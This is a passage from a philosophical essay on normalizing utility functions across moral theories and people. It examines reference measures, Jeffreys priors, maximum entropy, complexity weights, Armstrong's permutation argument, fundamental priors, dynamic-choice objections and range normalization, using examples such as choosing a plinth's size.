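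Some groups that are not compact, and in which the order of the changes matters, can have two Haar measures. An example is the group of shifts and rescalings of a bell curve with unknown mean and standard deviation σ. Its measures have densities 1/σ² and 1/σ, depending on whether a new change acts before or after the existing ones. Kass and Wasserman report that statisticians generally prefer 1/σ because of how well the resulting inferences behave. That reason doesn't obviously carry over to weighing theories.

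### Intervals and spaces of histories

Symmetry is less helpful for the plinth than for the statue. The plinth's side x ranges from 0 to 1 metre, and the area of a face, x², ranges from 0 to 1 square metre. Someone who saw no reason to favour either description might ask for a measure that is invariant under the change from x to x², so that x² has the same distribution as x.

Repeated squaring carries the interval from 1/4 to 1/2 onto the one from 1/16 to 1/4, then onto the one from 1/256 to 1/16, and so on towards 0. Repeatedly taking square roots carries the same interval onto the one from 1/2 to 0.71, then onto the one from 0.71 to 0.84, and so on towards 1. If each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, the intervals don't overlap, and together they fill all the space between 0 and 1. Invariance gives them all the same weight. As in the infinite lottery, that weight can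 only be zero, so the whole interior has weight zero and the measure gives weight only to the two extremes, a full-size plinth and no plinth at all.

If these two outcomes have weights p and 1 − p, then

Var(u) = p(1 − p)·(u(1) − u(0))²,

and variance normalization makes every function assign the same difference in value to the two extremes. For the utility functions x and −x² this gives an exchange rate of 1 and a best side of 0.5 m. A theory that likes medium-sized plinths and rates both extremes equally has a variance of zero, so the agent can't normalize it.

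Jaynes thought it obvious that no prior keeps its form under all changes of parameter, and he wanted invariance only between equivalent problems. That is reasonable, but for the plinth someone has to decide whether changing the parameter from side length to area gives an equivalent problem.

With outcomes as rich as complete histories, even the familiar measures disappear. Suppose that an outcome is a continuous curve showing how someone's welfare goes over a year, with no limit on how high or low it can go. Let the distance between two curves be the largest gap between them at any moment. The counterpart of length or volume would be a measure that stays the same when we add a fixed curve to every history. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence* (1992), give a short argument that there is no useful measure of this kind:

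1. Suppose that the ball of radius ε around some curve, meaning all the curves closer to it than ε, has a finite size.
2. Add to the central curve a bump of height ε/2 that lasts only for the second half of the year, or only for the second quarter, or only for the second eighth, and so on. This gives infinitely many new curves. Any two of them are ε/2 apart, since their bumps occur at different times.
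3. The balls of radius ε/4 around the new curves therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside the original ball.
4. Each small ball is a shifted copy of the others, so they all have the same size. Infinitely many equal sizes have a finite total only if each is zero.
5. Countably many balls of radius ε/4 cover the whole space, so the whole space has size zero.

The alternative is that every ball has infinite size. In n dimensions the argument fails at step 2, because a ball of radius ε/4 has 1/4ⁿ the volume of the large one, so at most 4ⁿ of them fit inside it. There is no such limit in infinitely many dimensions.

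One way to escape this result is to record welfare at separate times on a bounded scale. If each day's welfare lies between 0 and 1, we can treat it as uniformly distributed and independent of every other day's. One theory might value a year by its average welfare, and another only by its final reading. The average of 365 independent readings has a standard deviation √365 times smaller than a single reading's, so after normalization one unit of average welfare counts for about 19 units of final welfare. With hourly readings, it counts for about 94. The number grows without limit as readings become more frequent, so the agent's choice between a good year and a good ending would depend on how finely she divides time.

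Brownian motion avoids this. It describes a quantity that drifts at random, with independent changes in successive periods, and the corresponding measure on continuous curves is called Wiener measure. If welfare starts from a known level and drifts in this way, the variance of the yearly average is a third of the variance of the final level. One unit of average welfare then counts as much as √3, or about 1.7, units of final welfare, however strong the fluctuations are. This figure assumes that the fluctuations are equally strong all year. If welfare changed only in January, it would be close to 1, and if welfare changed only in December, it would be above 12.

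Wiener measure also has a centre, and adding a fixed curve to every history can turn a set of measure zero into one with positive measure. According to Hunt and colleagues, every probability measure on such a space has this defect. They therefore define only which sets are negligible, namely those for which some probability measure assigns zero to every shifted copy. This definition gives a meaning to statements such as "almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable". It does not help with variance normalization, which needs the sizes of sets that are not negligible.

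### Treating all labels alike

Armstrong tried to find a symmetry in the utility functions instead of the outcomes. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017) considers five strategies and two functions, u and v, that rank them differently. After suitable rescaling, both functions take the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, and differ only in which strategy gets which value. Some permutation ρ of the strategies therefore gives u(s) = v(ρ(s)) for every strategy s.

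The agent can then think of u and v as a single function w on a relabelled copy of the strategies, and of herself as unsure which strategy has which label. This is ordinary uncertainty about what a strategy will lead to, which expected utility theory already covers. With credence p in u and 1 − p in v, she should maximize pu + (1 − p)v. Simple mirror symmetry would have justified this only for p = 1/2.

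Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected that Armstrong's argument drew a conclusion its assumptions didn't support, and suggested in a comment that matching the strategies to their labels differently might change the recommendation. Armstrong correctly replied that it doesn't, because a different matching rearranges w and both alternatives together. But the suspicion has some basis, since the argument assumes that it makes no difference which strategies have the high values, and it counts each strategy once. If the agent splits one strategy into two versions, the lists of values may no longer match. Even when they do match, every normalization that depends only on the list of values gives the same result, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the variance to the range.

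On a finite list with at least two different values, matching the values also fixes the scale, because multiplying them by a positive number other than 1 changes the gap between the highest and lowest. Some infinite lists can match a rescaled version of themselves, which matters when we extend the argument to a continuum.

Call a continuous one-to-one map of the outcomes onto themselves, with a continuous inverse, a relabelling. Full independence of labels says that if N(u) is the normalized version of u, then relabelling the outcomes and normalizing gives the same result as normalizing first:

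N(u∘φ) = N(u)∘φ for every relabelling φ.

Here u∘φ assigns outcome x the value u(φ(x)). N must depend only on the preferences a function represents, so it also gives u and au + b the same normalized version whenever a is positive.

Take two continuous functions u and v on the interval from 0 to 1, each of which either rises throughout or falls throughout. Rescale them so that both have values from 0 to 1. For each x there is exactly one outcome φ(x) at which v has the value u(x), and φ is a relabelling. So

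u = v∘φ, and therefore N(u) = N(v)∘φ.

Relabelling never changes the highest or lowest value of a function, so N(u) and N(v) have the same range. For such functions, range normalization is the only method that is independent of labels. This agrees with the measure that was invariant under squaring. Independence of labels constrains functions of different shapes much less. No relabelling turns a steadily rising function into one that rises and then falls, so the requirement doesn't determine the exchange rate between them.

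No normalization can meet this requirement on the whole real line. Let u(x) = x, and let φ double every label, so that u∘φ is 2x. The functions x and 2x represent the same preferences, so both have the same normalized version, ax + b for some positive a. But by independence of labels, the normalized version of 2x is N(u)∘φ, which is 2ax + b. Then a = 2a, which is impossible because a is positive.

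The contradiction comes from the unbounded utilities, so restricting the outcomes to a bounded interval wouldn't remove it. If x can be any number strictly between 0 and 1 and the utility is ln x, then squaring the label x doubles the utility, and the same contradiction follows. Two bounded, increasing functions on the real line produce no contradiction, and the earlier argument shows that they must have equal ranges.

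Someone who prefers variance normalization can allow only relabellings that preserve the size of every region. Two functions are then relabelled versions of each other only if they take the same values in the same proportions, so their variances are equal. This seems the right way to extend Armstrong's argument. But the reference measure is what defines the sizes of regions, so the extended argument relies on a measure and does not provide one.

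### What the formal rules require

Statisticians have long needed priors for quantities they know little about, and they have devised rules for choosing them that don't depend on the parametrization. Harold Jeffreys proposed the best-known rule in 1946. It makes the prior density at x proportional to √I(x), where I(x) is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data can distinguish x from nearby values.

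If y = g(x) is another description of the same quantity, the Fisher information about y is I(x)/g′(x)². Its square root is √I(x)/|g′(x)|, which is how a density transforms under a change of variables. So if one person describes a cube by its side and another by its volume, and both use the square root of the Fisher information as their density, they get the same measure.

But they must first agree on what the data would be. Suppose that a measurement of the plinth gives a reading centred on g(x), with a normally distributed error of constant size s. Then

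I(x) = g′(x)²/s²,

so the density is proportional to g′(x), which makes g(x) uniform. With a ruler, g(x) is the side. The rule makes sides uniform, and the best plinth has a side of 0.52 m. With scales, g(x) is proportional to the volume, and the best side is 0.68 m. If the ruler's error is instead a constant percentage of the length, the density is proportional to 1/x and has an infinite total. Jeffreys's rule has replaced the choice between side and volume with a choice between a ruler and scales. For a statistician who has already measured something this is a real advance, because the instrument is a fact. An agent weighing two theories about plinths has measured nothing.

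Jeffreys did not always follow his own rule. For a bell curve with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, the rule gives the prior 1/σ², but he found the consequences unacceptable and used 1/σ instead. Kass and Wasserman document that he also came to see such priors as conventions, which scientists could settle by international agreement as they do units of measurement. A convention is often good enough in statistics because a large body of data overwhelms it, but Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous with small samples. Setting the exchange rate between two moral theories is like having no sample at all, since no evidence about the world corrects a badly chosen reference measure.

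The maximum entropy principle needs a background measure. On a finite list, the entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log p, which is greatest when all the probabilities are equal. On a continuum, Jaynes showed that the right counterpart of this quantity is

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) describes how densely the points of a finite list would be packed around x as the list approached the continuum. Without further information, the density that maximizes H is proportional to m(x), so the agent gets back what she put in. Jaynes acknowledged that the conclusions depend on m and hoped to derive it from symmetry. Kass and Wasserman call the procedure "rather circular", since choosing m is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

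Information reduces the dependence on m. Suppose the agent knows that plinths have an average side of half a metre. If m is uniform in side, the maximum entropy measure is too, and the exchange rate is 1.03. If m is uniform in volume, the measure has a density proportional to x²e^(−5.07x), and the exchange rate is 1.08. The best sides are 0.52 and 0.54 m, much closer than the 0.52 and 0.68 m she would get without the information. With enough facts of this kind, the choice of m might hardly matter. Gallery records could provide such facts about plinths, but it is hard to think of a record that would give the average population of all possible worlds.

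A third approach requires a distance between outcomes. Any smooth distance on a space defines a volume, and it is natural to call a measure "uniform" if it gives equal weight to equal volumes. Jeffreys's rule is a special case in which outcomes are far apart if they are easy to distinguish using data. For the plinth, the distance could just as well be the difference in side length, area or volume, and each choice makes the corresponding quantity uniform.

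An agent could define the distance between outcomes using the utility functions themselves, so that two outcomes are far apart if they differ greatly in value. This requires no separately chosen metric and doesn't depend on the parametrization, but combining a difference in u with a difference in v already requires an exchange rate. In simple cases the agent can solve for an exchange rate r for which the distance based on r yields a measure under which variance normalization gives r again. For the functions x and −x², the density is then proportional to √(r² + 4x²), and r is about 1.08, which gives a best side of 0.54 m.

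That answer is attractive for the plinth, but it has two drawbacks. First, if the agent takes a third theory seriously, the distances change, and so does the exchange rate between the first two theories. Second, every region has zero volume if outcomes can vary in more independent ways than there are theories, and real outcomes vary in far more ways than anyone has theories.

### Weights from complexity

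An agent could also give more weight to outcomes that are simpler to describe, a possibility that *Intertheoretic utility comparison* briefly raises for policies. In the standard version, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a description of x, and the weight of x is proportional to 2^(−K(x)). If no program is the beginning of another, the weights have a finite total. Every outcome with a finite description gets some weight, so the method also works on infinite lists.

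The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If each of two languages can be run in the other with an interpreter of at most c bits, then K differs between them by at most c, and the weights differ by at most a factor of 2^c before we rescale each set to a total of 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio of two variances, so by the earlier argument about measures that nearly agree, the exchange rates also differ by at most a factor of 2^c. This bound is useful for predicting a long series of observations, because the data eventually outweigh a constant factor, but it is weak for exchange rates, because even a 100-bit interpreter, which would be remarkably short, allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

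Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, illustrates the dependence on language with Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Two emeralds may each be green or blue. It seems simpler for both to have the same colour, so we might give "both green" and "both blue" a probability of 1/3 each and the two mixed cases 1/6 each. If we then see that one emerald is green, the probability that the other is green is 2/3. An emerald is grue if it is green and discovered first, or blue and discovered second. In a language with this word, one of the mixed cases becomes "both grue", which is as short as "both green". With a matching word for the other mixed case, the same preference for simplicity gives the mixed cases 1/3 each and the same-colour cases 1/6 each, and seeing one green emerald lowers the probability that the other is green to 1/3.

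Complexity weights also give the total view an infinite mean and variance, whatever the language. A program that prints 10^(10^k) need be only slightly longer than one that prints k, so the weight of a world with 10^(10^k) people falls no faster than some constant divided by k². The population grows much faster than k², so the weighted sums of the population and of its square both diverge.

### Privileged descriptions

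All these rules would give definite answers if one way of describing outcomes were objectively better than the others. Two philosophers have defended views of this kind, mainly to justify induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

*Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer 2009) discusses a driver, Sue, who has covered 100 miles in between one and two hours. The chance that the trip took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, but 2/3 if all average speeds are. Huemer proposes applying indifference to whichever quantity is explanatorily prior, as causes are prior to their effects and parts to the whole. For Sue's trip, that would seem to favour speed, since how fast she drove explains how long she took.

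The idea is appealing and would rule out coordinates like 1 − (1 − x)^100, but Sue's speed has causes too. At high speeds, the power a car needs to overcome air resistance grows roughly with the cube of the speed. If all levels of engine power between those for 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the chance rises to 0.80. The power depends in turn on the pressure on the pedal and on Sue's reasons for hurrying, and moving to an earlier cause could change the answer each time. The idea helps even less in choosing between side and volume, because neither seems to cause the other.

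The method gives guidance about sequences of events, but its bearing on variance is mixed. Consider 100 days that each go well or badly. Giving equal weight to all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences yields the symmetric measure for coin flips, which treats the days as independent. Huemer contrasts this with Laplace's distribution, which gives equal weight to each possible proportion of good days and so allows learning from experience. A theory that counts the good days has a standard deviation of 5 under the symmetric measure and 29 under Laplace's distribution. A theory that cares only whether the first day goes well has a standard deviation of 1/2 under both. After variance normalization, a good first day on the second theory therefore counts as much as 10 good days on the first theory under the symmetric measure, and as much as 58 under Laplace's distribution. The reason for preferring Laplace's distribution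 is that it supports induction, but it is not clear why a measure that only sets exchange rates between theories should have to do that.

Bradley instead appeals to metaphysics. Some properties are perfectly natural, meaning that everything else depends on them. The most likely candidates are the properties of fundamental physics. Hypotheses that state regularities in natural properties deserve higher priors, so "all emeralds are green" should get a higher one than "all emeralds are grue". Bradley rejects Rudolf Carnap's alternative, which gives priority to concepts tied to the senses, because it would make priors depend on the thinker's body. Someone who grew infrared receptors, for example, would have to change her priors about what the world is like.

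This is a good argument against grue, and probably the best reason to think that some descriptions are better than others. But Bradley acknowledges that it compares hypotheses only relative to a given set of fundamental properties, and doesn't determine how to divide probability between, for example, a Newtonian world and a quantum one. A reference measure over all possible outcomes would have to determine this.

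The approach can also be applied within a single physics. Classical statistical mechanics already has a natural measure, which is volume in the space of all particle positions and momenta. For a large isolated system, almost all of this volume consists of states of thermal equilibrium, in which nothing is alive. Inhabited states are extremely rare, and by far the most common of them are the smallest and briefest departures from equilibrium. If this measure were used to normalize variance, the exchange rate between two theories about the good life would depend almost entirely on how each compares a lifeless universe with one in which a single observer exists for a moment.

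## The agent's own prior as the reference measure

Defenders of variance normalization can reply that the reference measure need not be uniform. An agent who is unsure about morality already has a probability measure, her credences, and she could use it to weight the options. She would then not need a neutral way of describing plinths, populations or histories.

### From intuitive size to credences

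MacAskill did not commit to this reply when he first defended variance normalization in 2014. He appealed to an intuitive sense of how much of the space of possibilities a proposition takes up. For example, "Tim picks up a cup" takes up more than "Tim picks up a cup of whisky at a certain hour on a certain day". We can't explain the difference by counting possible worlds, because infinitely many worlds fit each proposition, so we need a measure. MacAskill named four candidates: volume in the space of particle positions and velocities, the length of a world's shortest description, maximum entropy, and the agent's fundamental prior. He left the choice open because a convincing case for one measure would have filled volumes, and because the choice seemed to matter little in practice, since people can apply the method using their intuitive grasp of size.

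The cup example doesn't support the second reason. Tim can't pick up a cup of whisky without picking up a cup, so one proposition is part of the other, and no measure can make the part larger than the whole. Our intuitions fail when neither proposition contains the other. For example, among cubic plinths with sides of up to a metre, those with sides under 50 cm have a larger measure than those with sides over 80 cm if side length is uniform (0.5 against 0.2), but a smaller one if volume is uniform (0.125 against 0.488). The exchange rate between two theories depends on comparisons of this kind.

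By 2020 MacAskill, together with Cotton-Barratt and Ord, had settled on the fourth candidate. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defines an option as a proposition the agent can make true, so her credence function already covers options, along with the decisions she might face and what she would choose in them. Using her current credences as the measure would make the exchange rates change whenever she learned something or made a decision, because those credences would change.

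A small example shows the trouble. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to utilitarianism and to an absolutist theory about lying, and expects two kinds of decision. In a share q of them she can lie or tell the truth, which makes a difference of one unit on the absolutist theory and none on utilitarianism. In the others she can save a life or not, which makes a difference of one unit on utilitarianism and none on the absolutist theory. If the two options in each decision have equal weight, a theory has a variance of 1/4 where it distinguishes them and 0 elsewhere. The expected variances are q/4 for absolutism and (1 − q)/4 for utilitarianism, so after normalization

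one lie counts for √((1 − q)/q) lives.

Now she must decide whether to tell a lie that would save two lives. The lie would also get her a post as a surgeon, where only a tenth of her later decisions would involve lying. If she tells the truth, she will remain a diplomat, and half of her later decisions will involve lying. If she is sure that she will lie, q is 0.1 and a lie counts as much as three lives, so she ought to tell the truth. If she is sure that she will tell the truth, q is 0.5 and a lie counts as much as one life, so she ought to lie. Whichever she does, she will wish she had done the other. The two options are equally good only if she is exactly 75% sure that she will lie. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have such cases in mind when they object that using current credences leads to problems of dynamic choice.

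They therefore propose the fundamental prior, which learning never changes. On a subjective Bayesian view, which allows people to start from different priors, which prior the agent has is simply a psychological fact. On an objective Bayesian view, further facts constrain her prior or determine it completely. They don't take sides, because she has some prior either way, and this is enough to define a variance, though the variance may be infinite for a theory such as the total view. They add that their other arguments would still work for someone who prefers to use current credences.

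### What the prior would have to be

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) reports that the economist Marcus Pivato, in his 2022 review *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord*, objected to the measure as an ad hoc addition without motivation or justification. The objection seems fair to the book, which introduces a measure to deal with split options and says little about where it comes from. The article does have a motive, which is to keep exchange rates fixed, but any unchanging measure would do that, including the credences the agent had when she turned eighteen.

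Gustafsson also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past. A defender can answer that a fundamental prior needn't be a past state of mind. Nobody ever had a complete set of credences before having any evidence, and many Bayesians treat the prior as a summary of the agent's present standards for judging evidence.

This answer helps, but it makes the prior hard to find. When an agent updates on evidence, she discards the possibilities it excludes and rescales the rest. Her present credences therefore show only the relative weights her prior gave the remaining possibilities. Two people with the same evidence, credences and candidate theories could still have different exchange rates, because one originally gave more weight to possibilities that both now know to be false.

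Subjective Bayesians may accept this. They must also accept that if one agent's prior is uniform over the side lengths of plinths and another's is uniform over their volumes, the two should choose different plinths, and neither is making a mistake. That is tolerable if normalization is only a way for each agent to reach a decision, but it is hard to accept if the exchange rate is supposed to measure how two theories really compare, since both agents are comparing the same theories.

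An objective Bayesian faces the indifference problem again, because she has to know which prior the facts single out. Her candidates come from symmetry, maximum entropy, simplicity and natural properties, and they all depend on how the possibilities are described. If the facts constrain the prior without fixing it, she gets a range of exchange rates. She can fairly reply that this is now a problem for epistemology in general, not just for variance normalization. But, as with Jeffreys's rule, evidence can't correct a poor choice here, because the proposal takes the exchange rates from the prior she starts with, before any evidence.

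### Why the chance of facing an option should matter

In the example of the lie, a theory gets more weight per unit when the agent expects it to matter in fewer of her decisions. If 99% of her decisions involve lying, one lie counts for about a tenth of a life. If 1% do, it counts for about ten lives. Someone who wants to give the theories equal influence will regard this as correct, because a theory that matters in fewer decisions needs more weight in each. But it would be absurd as a claim about morality, because how wrong it is to lie, compared with letting someone die, doesn't depend on how often one expects to be tempted to lie.

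Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims for normalization and leave open which one their method serves. Normalization could describe how theories actually compare, replace the true comparison with a fairer one, or supply a common scale where no true comparison exists. Their complaint about shifting scales mainly concerns the first aim, for which the probability of facing an option seems irrelevant. If the aim is to give theories equal influence, that probability does matter, but the relevant decisions are surely the ones the agent is likely to face. The prior she would have before knowing that she is human, or has a job, is a poor guide to those decisions. Her current credences are a better guide, but the article rejects them. So apart from the need for some fixed scale, it is hard to find an aim for which the fundamental prior is clearly the right choice.

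The voting-power theorem also requires a second prior, over how the options score under the agent's existing credences. This prior can't be her own, because it has to treat all the options alike, and real agents are confident, for instance, that a massacre scores badly on nearly every theory they take seriously.

The assumption matters because a little extra credence in a theory u brings an expected improvement, for each pair of options A and B, proportional to

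(probability density of a tie between A and B) · (u(A) − u(B))².

Symmetry makes the first factor the same for every pair on a menu, which leaves the squared differences and hence the variance. If the agent used her actual opinions instead, the first factor could differ between pairs. In the trolley problem with a doomsday option, neither theory comes close to favouring doomsday, so a tie between doomsday and diverting the trolley has a density of practically zero. Doomsday would then add almost nothing to the total for utilitarianism and would no longer reduce that theory's influence over ordinary trolley cases. This looks like an improvement, but the resulting method is no longer variance normalization, and it is harder to apply because the agent can't tell which options are nearly tied until she has put the theories on a common scale.

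### Broad and narrow normalization

The article's version of broad normalization averages the variance over all menus the agent might face, weighting each menu by her prior probability of facing it. Sepielli suggested a simpler version that pools all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject pooling partly because, on many theories, the value of an option depends on what else is available.

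The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two menus, each with two options. One theory values the options at 0 and 1 on the first menu and at 10 and 11 on the second. Another values them at 0 and 1 on both. Averaging over menus gives each theory a standard deviation of 1/2. Pooling gives the first theory a standard deviation of 5.02, so it gets about a tenth of the second theory's weight, although the same amount is at stake on both theories in every decision. Averaging seems right here. But the formula in the article's theorem compares every pair of options, including pairs from different menus, because the theorem assumes that whether an option appears doesn't depend on which others do.

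MacAskill's position has changed. He defended broad normalization in 2014, the 2020 book tentatively favours a narrow account, and the article of the same year favours a broad one. The book's two main reasons for going narrow are the difficulty of knowing where an act ranks among all possible acts and what it calls infectious incomparability. If a theory treats many options as incomparable, a small credence in it threatens to make nearly every decision unresolvable, and the book holds that narrow accounts can deal with this in a principled way. The article grants that broad normalization is much harder to use, but replies that the broad account states what makes a choice correct under moral uncertainty, and that which rule people should try to follow is a separate question.

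The cyclic choices described earlier count against the narrow version. An agent who makes them might pay for each exchange and end up where she began, but poorer. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this threat is real. They cite Arif Ahmed, who argues that an agent who foresees the cycle can avoid exploitation by regulating her own choices. Gustafsson replies that a very weak form of backward induction (reasoning from the last choice to the first) defeats Ahmed's solution.

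Gustafsson also has an argument that needs no cycle. An agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them, she doesn't know which, to 60%. The news also determines which decision she will face:

| News favours | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
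| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

With two options on the menu, narrow normalization gives both theories the same gap between them, so the agent follows whichever theory has 60% and goes up in either case. Now evaluate that plan in advance, supposing that theory 1 is true. The news then has a 60% chance of favouring it, so going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down is certain to give 4. By symmetry, the same holds if theory 2 is true. She follows a plan that is worse on every theory in which she has any credence, and we can see this without comparing the theories at all. (A longer version of the case removes the link between the news and the stakes.)

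Normalizing over all the plans available at the start would avoid this result. Gustafsson objects that the agent's choice would then depend on options no longer open to her, and concludes that no method can avoid both problems without comparing the theories.

But a fixed exchange rate avoids both problems. Suppose one unit of theory 1 counts for r units of theory 2. After news for theory 1, going up is better only if 0.6r > 0.4 × 3, which requires r to be above 2. After news for theory 2, it is better only if 0.6 > 0.4 × 3r, which requires r to be below 1/2. No value of r meets both conditions, so she will not go up both times. Her choice also doesn't depend on options that are no longer available, since r stays the same whatever the rest of the decision tree contains. This is the best argument for the article's combination of broad normalization with an unchanging prior, although any other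 fixed exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, would pass the same test.

Duplicate options are a further problem for narrow normalization. A measure handles the case in which an agent divides one option into two. But as Gustafsson points out, if she adds a duplicate of an option to her menu, the original and the duplicate together have a higher prior credence than the original alone, so the variances can change even though nothing morally relevant has changed.

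The narrow version considers only the present decision, but it still needs a measure over an infinite space if that decision offers a continuum of options. Suppose someone is choosing what share of her income to give away. Every share is certain to be available, so the probability of facing each option is the same, and she again needs a uniform measure on an interval. She could instead weight the shares by how likely she is to choose them, but those likelihoods depend on the exchange rate she is trying to find. This weighting would also give every theory a variance of zero once she is sure of her choice.

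The broad version has the same gap. A prior over menus determines how often each menu comes up, but not how to weight the options within it. If an agent is certain that she will only ever choose plinths, and that each time she can have any side length up to a metre, her prior over menus leaves no uncertainty, but the exchange rate still depends on whether side length or volume is uniform. The authors restrict their argument to finite menus, where they weight each option equally.

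### Learning the size of the universe

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, which proposes another way of normalizing. Suppose we normalize while we are unsure how large the universe is, and then find out. According to Dai, we will put almost all our efforts into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out larger than we expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller.

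The objection applies equally to variance normalization with a fundamental prior. Suppose that the universe has room for either 10¹⁰ or 10²⁰ future lives, and that the agent's prior probability for the larger number is π. In either case she can devote her efforts to the future, which secures all of those lives, or to people alive today. The total view values the first option at the number of lives secured and the second at 0. A rival view, on which only present people matter, values them at 0 and 1. The rival view has a variance of 1/4. The expected variance of the total view is

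π · (10²⁰)²/4 + (1 − π) · (10¹⁰)²/4,

and the second term is negligible unless π is minute. One unit of the rival view therefore counts for 10²⁰ · √π lives. Measured in that unit, what is at stake on the total view is 1/√π in the larger universe and ten billion times less in the smaller one.

| Prior probability of the larger universe | Stakes on the total view, larger universe | Credence in it needed to favour the future there | Stakes on the total view, smaller universe |
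| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 41% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1/100 | 10 | 9% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |

So Dai is right about the smaller universe whatever the agent's prior. Even in the last row, she would need a credence of more than 99.99999% in the total view before it affected her choice. The other half of the objection depends on how surprised she is to learn that the universe is large. If she had thought the two sizes equally likely, this gives the total view only a modest advantage, but if she had thought a large universe very improbable, the total view dominates.

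Her prior also keeps affecting her choices after the question is settled. Suppose two people now know that the universe is the smaller one and agree about everything else. If one started with a π of 1/2 and the other with a π of one in a million, their exchange rates differ by a factor of about 700.

A defender could accept all this. On the total view, more is at stake in a larger universe, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a theory to be able to treat some decisions as more important than others. But if the universe is in fact small, the total view had its equal share of influence only in possibilities that were not real, and it has practically no effect on what the agent does.

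In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai returns to an earlier suggestion that total utilitarians should have traded away influence in a universe like ours for influence in universes with far more resources, and so might reasonably act as if they had. Dai notes that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument. Variance normalization with a fundamental prior has much the same effect as the trade, whether or not a total utilitarian would have agreed to it.

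The agent could instead renormalize with her new credences once she knows the size. Both views would then have equal stakes in the smaller universe, and with 60% credence in the total view she would work for the future. But if she had thought both sizes equally likely before learning which was true, then by her exchange rate at that time she should help present people if the universe turned out to be small. She would have given something up to prevent her later self from changing course. The fundamental prior was meant to remove this kind of dynamic problem.

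In reply to Dai, Armstrong tried normalizing each utility function separately for every possible size of the universe. He saw at once that this gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and that averaging the separately normalized values over the possible sizes no longer gives a rescaled version of the original function. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more.

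The flaw is serious because separate normalization can reverse a theory's preferences. In the example, it divides the total view's values by a number proportional to 10¹⁰ in the smaller universe and 10²⁰ in the larger. Suppose that both sizes are equally likely, and that the agent can save either one life if the universe is small or a billion lives if it is large. The total view favours the second option by a factor of a billion. After Armstrong's repair, the options are worth amounts proportional to 1/10¹⁰ and 10⁹/10²⁰, so the first is ten times better. The agent is therefore giving equal say to a different theory from the total view.

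### People with different priors

Variance normalization was also meant for comparing the utilities of different people, whose fundamental priors may differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who aggregates preferences already has to deal with differing priors. As John Broome pointed out, when people with coherent preferences disagree about probabilities, no coherent social preference can always respect their unanimous preferences. We therefore have to fix a single credence function anyway, and variance normalization can use it.

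This reply covers choices under uncertainty, but people often choose between outcomes that they know. Suppose that Ann, whose utility is x, and Ben, whose utility is −x², have to agree on a plinth for their gallery, and both know what each plinth would be like. Range normalization gives a side of 0.5 m without using anyone's credences. Variance normalization still needs a prior, even though nothing is uncertain. With a shared prior, the side is 0.52 m if sides are uniform and 0.68 m if volumes are. If we normalize each person's utility by their own prior, with sides uniform for Ann and volumes for Ben, the exchange rate is 0.91 and the side is 0.45 m. If they swap priors, the side is 0.77 m. Both of these compromises fall outside the range between the two shared-prior answers.

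People can also misreport their preferences, which theories cannot do. Variance normalization offers some protection against this, because multiplying all one's utilities by ten has no effect on the normalized function. Changing their relative sizes doesn't help either, provided that everyone agrees about which options are likely to be in contention. The voting-power argument implies that a person with true utility u who reports w can expect a benefit proportional to the covariance of w and u. Among all functions with a given variance, u itself has the highest covariance with u, apart from an added constant, so the person does best by reporting u.

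That changes if her beliefs differ from the official measure. Let m(x) be the official weight of option x, m′(x) the weight she thinks it should have, and μ′ the mean of u under m′. She now maximizes the covariance under m′ while the rules hold the variance under m fixed, and her best report satisfies

w(x) − (mean of w under m) ∝ (m′(x)/m(x)) · (u(x) − μ′).

A strategic voter who thinks an option is ten times as likely to be in contention as the official measure implies should exaggerate its distance from the average tenfold. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned that shared beliefs about election outcomes are far from the reality, and that the resulting strategic behaviour is particularly bad for a normalization method. Range normalization also rewards exaggeration, since a strategic voter would rate every option at the very top or bottom of the scale. But if everyone does so, the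 election amounts to approval voting, a fairly good system in which people mark the candidates they find acceptable.

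## Comparing utilities without a measure over outcomes

Several methods put utility functions on a common scale without a reference measure. They take the scale from each function's extreme values, from the agent's credences, from an imagined bargain between theories, or from a good to which all the theories assign value. These inputs also cause difficulties, some of which are much like those a measure causes.

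### Best and worst outcomes

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule, because it gives everyone's worst outcome utility 0 and everyone's best outcome utility 1. Ted Lockhart brought it into the debate on moral uncertainty in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. The agent replaces each function u with

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

and takes the credence-weighted sum. The scale depends only on the highest and lowest values of u. Describing a plinth by its volume instead of its side changes its label but not its value, so the choice of coordinate makes no difference, and neither do duplicate options. For functions that rise or fall throughout an interval, this is the only method that is independent of labels, as we saw earlier.

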